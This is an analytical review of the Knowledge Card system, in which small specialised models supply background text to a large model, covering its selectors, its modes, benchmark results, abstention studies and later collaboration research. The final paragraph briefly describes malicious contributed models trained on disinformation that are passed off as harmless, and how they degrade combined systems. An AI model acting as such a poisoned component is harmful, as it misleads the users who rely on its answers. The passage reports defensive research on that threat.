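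Performance fell when the relevance selector let more documents through. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that the selectors protect quality. The drop also suggests a limit of the factuality selector, since a larger pool would do little harm if that selector reliably picked the most useful documents. The factuality selector ignores relevance, so it can choose a true but useless statement over a helpful one.

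### Top-down mode: letting the base model ask

Bottom-up mode runs every card on every question, so each added card increases the computation required. With 1,000 cards, it would generate 3,000 documents per question and discard nearly all of them. Top-down mode avoids this by first asking the base model "Do you need more information? (Yes or No)". To show the model when to answer yes, the prompt includes worked examples with some questions it can answer alone and others it gets wrong without help. If the model answers no, it goes straight to the final answer.

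If the base model answers yes, the program chooses a card in one of two ways. In automatic selection, it prompts the base model to say what kind of information it needs, then uses MPNet to match the reply to short descriptions that the cards' contributors supplied. For the question about Brady, the paper's example reply is "The state Tom Brady is from." In explicit selection, the program lists the descriptions, which in the example are sports, biomedical literature, language-processing papers and books, and the base model picks one.

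In top-down mode, the chosen card writes three documents, and the factuality selector adds the one with the highest score to the prompt. The published algorithm for this mode has no shortening step, so FactKB has no summary to compare with an original. Feng and colleagues don't explain how they then compute FactKB's half of the score. FactKB may therefore meaningfully affect the score only in bottom-up mode.

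Knowledge Card describes top-down mode as a loop in which the program repeats the yes/no question after each document until the base model answers no, but the paper's settings allow at most one iteration. (The published algorithm counts from zero, so read literally it might allow a second.) With a single document, the base model can't collect one fact from a sports card and another from a politics card. In the example, the document provides the fact that Brady comes from San Mateo, and the base model has to supply Feinstein's name from its own parameters. The reported results therefore mostly measure the effect of one well-chosen document and provide little evidence about a longer search.

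On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Knowledge Card's automatic selection mostly chose the Wikipedia and YAGO cards. For some subjects, such as jurisprudence and American history, the choices were more spread out because no card was an obvious match. Feng and colleagues suggest using such patterns to spot subjects that need a new card. The patterns could equally mean that a few encyclopaedic cards supply most of the useful knowledge for general questions, and that specialised cards matter only for specialised uses.

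### When the base model misjudges what it knows

Top-down mode depends on the yes/no question, since a base model that wrongly answers no gets no outside knowledge. Feng and colleagues tried two other wordings, "Is more information needed here?" and "Would you like additional information?" All three wordings got the same answer in 79.9% of cases. Whether that shows consistency depends on how often the answer was yes, since a model that answered yes at random 90% of the time would still give all three the same answer in 73% of cases.

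Tsvetkov's group also compared the model's yes/no answers about whether it needed help with its final answers. Most final answers were correct whether or not the model had asked for help, which the group read as a sign that models have a basic ability to recognise what they know. This evidence is incomplete, because a model that asked for help and then answered correctly might have been right without it. The errors are easier to interpret. In a noticeable share of cases, the model was overconfident, declining help and then answering incorrectly. In others, it asked for help and was still wrong, which suggests that the card didn't supply the missing knowledge.

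*Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024), the group's follow-up on overconfidence, compared ways of deciding when a model should decline to answer, using three models and four datasets. One method was Knowledge Card's yes/no question, with yes counting as a decision to decline. With ChatGPT, it led to the right decision in only 47–55% of cases, depending on the dataset. Methods that prompt a model to judge itself did worst as a group, averaging 47.5%. The test seems to have left out the worked examples that Knowledge Card puts before the question, so it may understate how well the original version works.

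Their remedy was to have models check each other's answers. In Cooperate, other models, or the same model prompted to act as experts in several fields, comment on a proposed answer, and a judge model accepts or rejects it. In Compete, other models argue for alternative answers, and the first model declines to answer if it changes its answer in most cases. In 9 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, one of these methods had the highest accuracy on the questions the model answered. Compete achieves this partly by declining too often. With ChatGPT on MMLU, 94.7% of the answers it gave were correct, but only 60.2% of its decisions to answer or decline were right, compared with 74.3% for a simpler method that samples several answers and checks how often they agree.

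The follow-up also tested a procedure close to top-down mode. If the model declines to answer, the program retrieves a document and prompts the model again. A second refusal signals a failed search. The procedure cut the rate of wrong answers by 21% to 57%. However, the methods missed gaps in the models' knowledge unevenly. On questions about elections held in 2023, after the models' training data ended, the models were less likely to decline when the election was in Africa or Asia.

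*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that included ones with unknown answers, false premises or outdated information. Increasing a model's size did little to help it decline to answer when it should, and the extra training that improves reasoning made models 24% worse at declining, on average. A newer base model would therefore not necessarily be better at identifying when to consult a card.

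The cards cannot decline a question, so each one generates text for every question it receives, however far the question is from its subject. *EARS* (2026) explores an alternative for systems of many models, in which a specialised model can decline a task and the system uses its explanation to coordinate the others. In Knowledge Card, that would let the biomedical card decline the question about Tom Brady instead of generating three documents for the relevance selector to discard.

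## What the tests of Knowledge Card and its successors show

In 2023, Feng and colleagues tested Knowledge Card on general knowledge, on recognising unreliable news, and on questions about an election held after the base model's training ended. It scored highest on every test, but the published leads are relative percentages, which look larger than the differences in score. For example, the 57.3% lead on election questions is a gap of about 32 points, between 55.6 and 87.5.

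The table gives percentage scores with Codex as the base model. Among the competitors, RePlug retrieves documents, while Recitation and GRTR prompt Codex to write background text from memory. Flan-PaLM is a Google model about three times the size of Codex.

| Test | Codex alone | Best competitor | Bottom-up | Top-down, automatic | Top-down, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.3 | 72.2 (Flan-PaLM) | 70.7 | 72.0 | 72.8 |
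| Unreliable news, two-way | 65.6 | 78.8 (RePlug) | 89.8 | 86.4 | 91.3 |
| Unreliable news, four-way | 52.8 | 64.2 (Recitation) | 70.6 | 63.0 | 69.4 |
| MidtermQA, open question | 55.1 | 55.6 (GRTR) | 83.6 | 87.5 | 75.3 |
| MidtermQA, two-way | 90.9 | 89.3 (Recitation) | 81.6 | 89.5 | 91.9 |
| MidtermQA, four-way | 60.8 | 65.3 (RePlug) | 64.5 | 63.0 | 67.6 |

### General knowledge and unreliable news

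On MMLU, the best mode raised Codex's score by 4.5 points, or 6.6%, putting it only 0.6 points ahead of Flan-PaLM. With nearly 16,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so that lead could be due to chance.

Recitation achieved most of Knowledge Card's gain over Codex without cards or any other outside knowledge. It scored 71.9, less than a point below the best version of Knowledge Card. This fits the later evidence that models often fail to recall facts they have stored. On a broad exam like MMLU, a card may mostly help the base model recall facts it has already stored.

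The gain was much larger on the unreliable news test, in which the model sorts 2,999 articles either into true and false or into trusted news, hoaxes, propaganda and satire. On the two-way version, the gain was 25.7 points. However, ChatGPT without cards did slightly better on that version than Codex with RePlug, and adding cards raised ChatGPT's score by at most 5.6 points. Much of the improvement over Codex therefore seems to reflect how badly Codex did on this task.

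The headline results also use whichever mode did best on each test. Feng and colleagues expected bottom-up mode to suit news, which draws on several subjects, but explicit selection had higher balanced accuracy on the two-way version. On the open election questions, explicit selection did 12 points worse than automatic selection. Someone using Knowledge Card on a new task wouldn't know in advance which mode to pick, and could lose much of the gain by choosing the wrong one.

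### New facts about an election

MidtermQA covers 510 races for Congress and governor in the 2022 midterm elections. In the open version, the model has to name the winner of a race. In the two-way version, it chooses between the two front-runners, and the four-way version adds two other politicians from the same state. For this test, Feng and colleagues added the card trained on news about the elections.

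Automatic selection raised exact match (the share of answers identical to the correct name) from 55.1% to 87.5%. In the 88 races that the incumbent did not win, Codex alone got one right, compared with 77 for automatic selection, 63 for bottom-up mode and 42 for explicit selection. This is the strongest result in the 2023 tests, because Codex could hardly have known these winners and the card must have supplied most of them. Knowledge Card still made mistakes, such as answering Jim Banks for Indiana's 2nd district when he represented a different Indiana district.

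The 88 races account for less than half of the overall gain. If all 510 races counted towards the score, Codex got about 281 right and automatic selection about 446. Of the 165 additional correct answers, 76 came from the 88 races and 89 from races the incumbent won. Codex could have learned those incumbents' names from its training text. The card may have helped it recall obscure members of Congress, or supplied their names in the form the scoring required. States had also redrawn their districts before the election, so some incumbents ran in seats with new numbers.

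The two-way version leaves little room for new knowledge to help. A model that identified every re-elected incumbent and guessed in the other 88 races would score about 91%, the same as Codex alone. But this version does show that added text can do harm, since bottom-up mode lowered the score by more than nine points, to 81.6%. One likely reason is that the election card had to compete with cards that had no information about the election.

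### Cards compared with retrieval

Feng and colleagues claim that cards store knowledge better than retrieval does. They compared the two on unreliable news, limiting Knowledge Card to its Wikipedia card and having RePlug, a retrieval system, search Wikipedia. Knowledge Card's bottom-up mode scored 90.0% on the two-way task and 65.3% on the four-way task, while the better version of RePlug scored 78.8% and 57.5%. Weijia Shi, a co-author of Knowledge Card, had led the work on RePlug, so the researchers knew that system well.

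But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a card. Feng and colleagues describe earlier systems, including RePlug, as mostly adding one piece of outside text at a time, whereas bottom-up mode adds three. Top-down mode also adds just one, and its best lead over RePlug was 1.9 points on the two-way version and 2.6 on the four-way version. Much of bottom-up mode's advantage could therefore come from adding more documents. A fairer test would put the same number of retrieved passages through the same selectors. Feng and colleagues say Knowledge Card could accept such passages, but they didn't run this test.

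The same experiment only partly supports the idea that many cards are better than one. On the two-way version, the Wikipedia card alone did as well in bottom-up mode as the full collection, which scored 89.8%. On the four-way version, the other cards added about five points.

In a second comparison, a retrieval method from Si and colleagues searched the same election news that the card had learned from and passed what it found to Codex. Codex then scored 52.1% on the open questions, three points lower than it did with no articles. The articles must have contained many of the answers, since the card learned them from there, so either the search fetched the wrong articles or Codex failed to use the right ones. A search system would easily confuse articles about hundreds of similar races, but Feng and colleagues don't report how often the retrieved text included the winner's name. The results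 show that a small model can learn new facts from news and pass them on, but the failure of one retrieval set-up doesn't show that a good search system would have done worse than the card.

Later evidence mostly favours retrieval. *A Survey on Retrieval And Structuring Augmented Generation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that retrieval consistently beats fine-tuning for both existing and new knowledge. That comparison fine-tunes the model that answers the question, whereas a card is a separate model. But a card memorises its facts through the same kind of training, so it probably has the same weakness.

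Knowledge cards might work better if they were built from a different type of model. In *Bidirectional LMs are Better Knowledge Memorizers?*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), including Feng, trained models on facts from Wikipedia's "Did you know" entries. Models that predict the next word, as the cards do, were 23% less accurate on the main measure than models that use the words on both sides of a gap, as FactKB does. The researchers then used groups of these two-sided models as outside knowledge stores for a large model, which improved accuracy by up to 29.1%.

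How much outside text helps also depends on what the base model already knows. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) used 250 questions about inertial confinement fusion, a method of producing fusion energy. Retrieval raised Gemma 4's score from 34.7 to between 48 and 50, but GPT-5.4's only from 63.2 to about 64. Cards would probably also help a stronger base model less than they helped Codex, except on recent events or private material that the model could not have learned.

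### The 2026 re-test in MoCo

The group returned to Knowledge Card in a much broader comparison. *MoCo* (Feng, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library with 26 methods of model collaboration, in which several separately trained models produce one answer or one combined model. In its simple version of Knowledge Card, each model writes a paragraph of background, and one model answers the question using all the paragraphs.

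They tested the methods on two groups of three models. The specialised models were fine-tuned on different sets of instructions. The general models were Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, open models from three developers. The table compares Knowledge Card with the best single model in each group. Instruction following is scored by a reward model, which rates the quality of an answer, and these scores are converted to a scale from 0 to 1 before they enter the average.

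| Domain | Specialised: best single model | Specialised: Knowledge Card | General: best single model | General: Knowledge Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | .588 | .494 | .504 | .492 |
| Mathematics | .774 | .761 | .834 | .814 |
| Reasoning | .418 | .438 | .413 | .454 |
| Safety | .586 | .488 | .495 | .438 |
| Coding | .553 | .386 | .614 | .640 |
| Instruction following | 1.387 | −0.157 | 8.402 | 2.100 |
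| Average | .549 | .471 | .582 | .534 |

Knowledge Card beat the best single model in only three of the twelve comparisons: reasoning in both groups, and coding in the general group. The coding test has 114 problems, so that gain is about three more correct solutions. Across all the methods, collaboration beat the best single model in 61% of comparisons, so Knowledge Card did poorly for a collaboration method.

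The results on general questions are most relevant to the 2023 tests, because those questions include a corrected version of MMLU. Knowledge Card raised Codex's MMLU score by 4.5 points in those tests, but here it lowered the average score on general questions by 9.4 points in the specialised group and 1.2 points in the general group.

Still, this is weak evidence against the original system. The group says that MoCo is not a reproducibility study, and its description of Knowledge Card mentions no selectors to remove irrelevant or false text. More importantly, none of the models had been trained as a card, on a body of knowledge that the others lacked. The specialised models were trained on different collections of instructions and conversations, so their paragraphs may have contained little information that the answering model lacked. Background knowledge is also of limited use for coding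 or for deciding whether to refuse a harmful request. The library includes two factual-recall datasets, PopQA and WikiDYK, but the published comparison has no separate knowledge domain.

*The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems* (Feng, Panaganti and colleagues, 2026), a related study by the group, covers part of this gap. It tested four other ways of combining the specialised models, but not Knowledge Card. On WikiDYK, which asks about facts from "Did you know" entries, the models averaged 4.4 on their own, and the combined systems scored between 3.3 and 6.0 before any further training. On PopQA, the models averaged 15.8 alone, and the best combination reached 17.8. Collaboration can't do much for factual recall if none of the models has learned the facts, so Knowledge Card needs cards with different knowledge.

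### From cards to contributed models

Feng and colleagues had hoped that people outside the group would build and share cards. In *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (first released in June 2026), Feng, Wang and colleagues tried a version of this with existing models. They asked 236 researchers to contribute language models from their own work and received 61 models. They then combined up to 32 of these, with an average size of 5.3 billion parameters, using 14 methods from MoCo, none of which was Knowledge Card.

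The comparison models were mostly open models from 2024, the median year of the contributed models. They included Llama 3.1 405B, which has more than twice as many parameters as the 32 contributed models together. In each domain, the best combined system beat the strongest comparison model, scoring 81.3% against 78.5% on general questions, 79.7% against 75.7% on reasoning, 37.0% against 34.8% on knowledge and 69.0% against 56.6% on safety.

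The headline improvement of up to 15.42% is again a relative percentage, averaged over five domains. One of these is instruction following, where the reward score rose from 8.4 to 12.2, or 46%. That percentage means little because the reward scale has an arbitrary zero point and answers can score below it. In the other four domains, the best systems improved by about 9% on average. On knowledge, the domain closest to Knowledge Card's purpose, the gain was just over two points.

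The three best methods overall changed the parameters of the contributed models. The top method, Model Swarms, first trained a copy of Qwen-2.5-7B to imitate each contributed model, then moved the copies through the space of possible parameter values to search for a better set. The resulting model costs about 76 times less to run per question than the large Llama model. However, it no longer has separate parts that can be removed, so if a contributor withdrew, the group would have to repeat the search to remove that contributor's influence. Knowledge Card is easier to update because it only adds text to a prompt.

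Methods closer to top-down mode did worse as the collection of models grew. Prompt routing uses written descriptions to pick one model for each question, much as explicit selection picks a card, and the group found that the right one was harder to choose from a larger collection. But adding a relevant specialist, in this case a coding model, helped routing a lot. That fits the MidtermQA result, where one card held exactly the knowledge the questions required.

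The experiments support the idea that different contributors add something useful. With the number of models fixed at eight, the most varied collections did 13.8% better on average than the least varied ones, so the gains don't come only from running more models. But a model's own test score barely predicted how much it would help a combined system (the correlation was below 0.18). A community would therefore have to test each contributed model together with the others, which takes far more work than ranking them individually.

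In a blind comparison on 75 questions, thirty paid annotators preferred the combined system to a contributor's individual model in 70.9% of judgements about factuality and in 70.8% overall. The individual model was small, and the combined system was not compared with Llama or another large system. The factuality result appears to rest on only 25 questions, and the published confidence intervals account for differences between annotators but not for the choice of questions. Annotators may also have favoured answers that merely sounded accurate, especially on unfamiliar subjects.

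The group also compared its best combined systems with four newer and much larger open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6. The combined systems outperformed all four on 5 of the 15 tasks, including PopQA and WikiDYK, while the newer models led on mathematics and other reasoning tasks. The wins on factual recall are encouraging, but the group had tuned its systems on examples from the same datasets. PopQA and WikiDYK both score an answer by how closely its characters match the reference, so some of the lead could come from learning the expected form of an answer.

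The project was still far from the community effort proposed in 2023. All 61 models came from academic laboratories, which took part by letting the group use an existing model. Forty-seven of them were adapted from Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1, so they shared much of their underlying training. The group chose the models, assembled the systems and ran them centrally. It says that rules for who may contribute and how people may use the result remain future work.

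In 2023, Feng and colleagues warned that someone could submit a card trained on disinformation or propaganda and present it as a harmless source. In *Among Us* (2026), Yang, Ding and colleagues found that malicious models lowered the performance of combined systems by an average of 7.1% on reasoning and 7.9% on safety. They also found that outside supervision restored about 95% of the original performance. In the tests by Feng, Wang and colleagues, systems that chose one model for each answer were much more vulnerable than systems that combined several answers.
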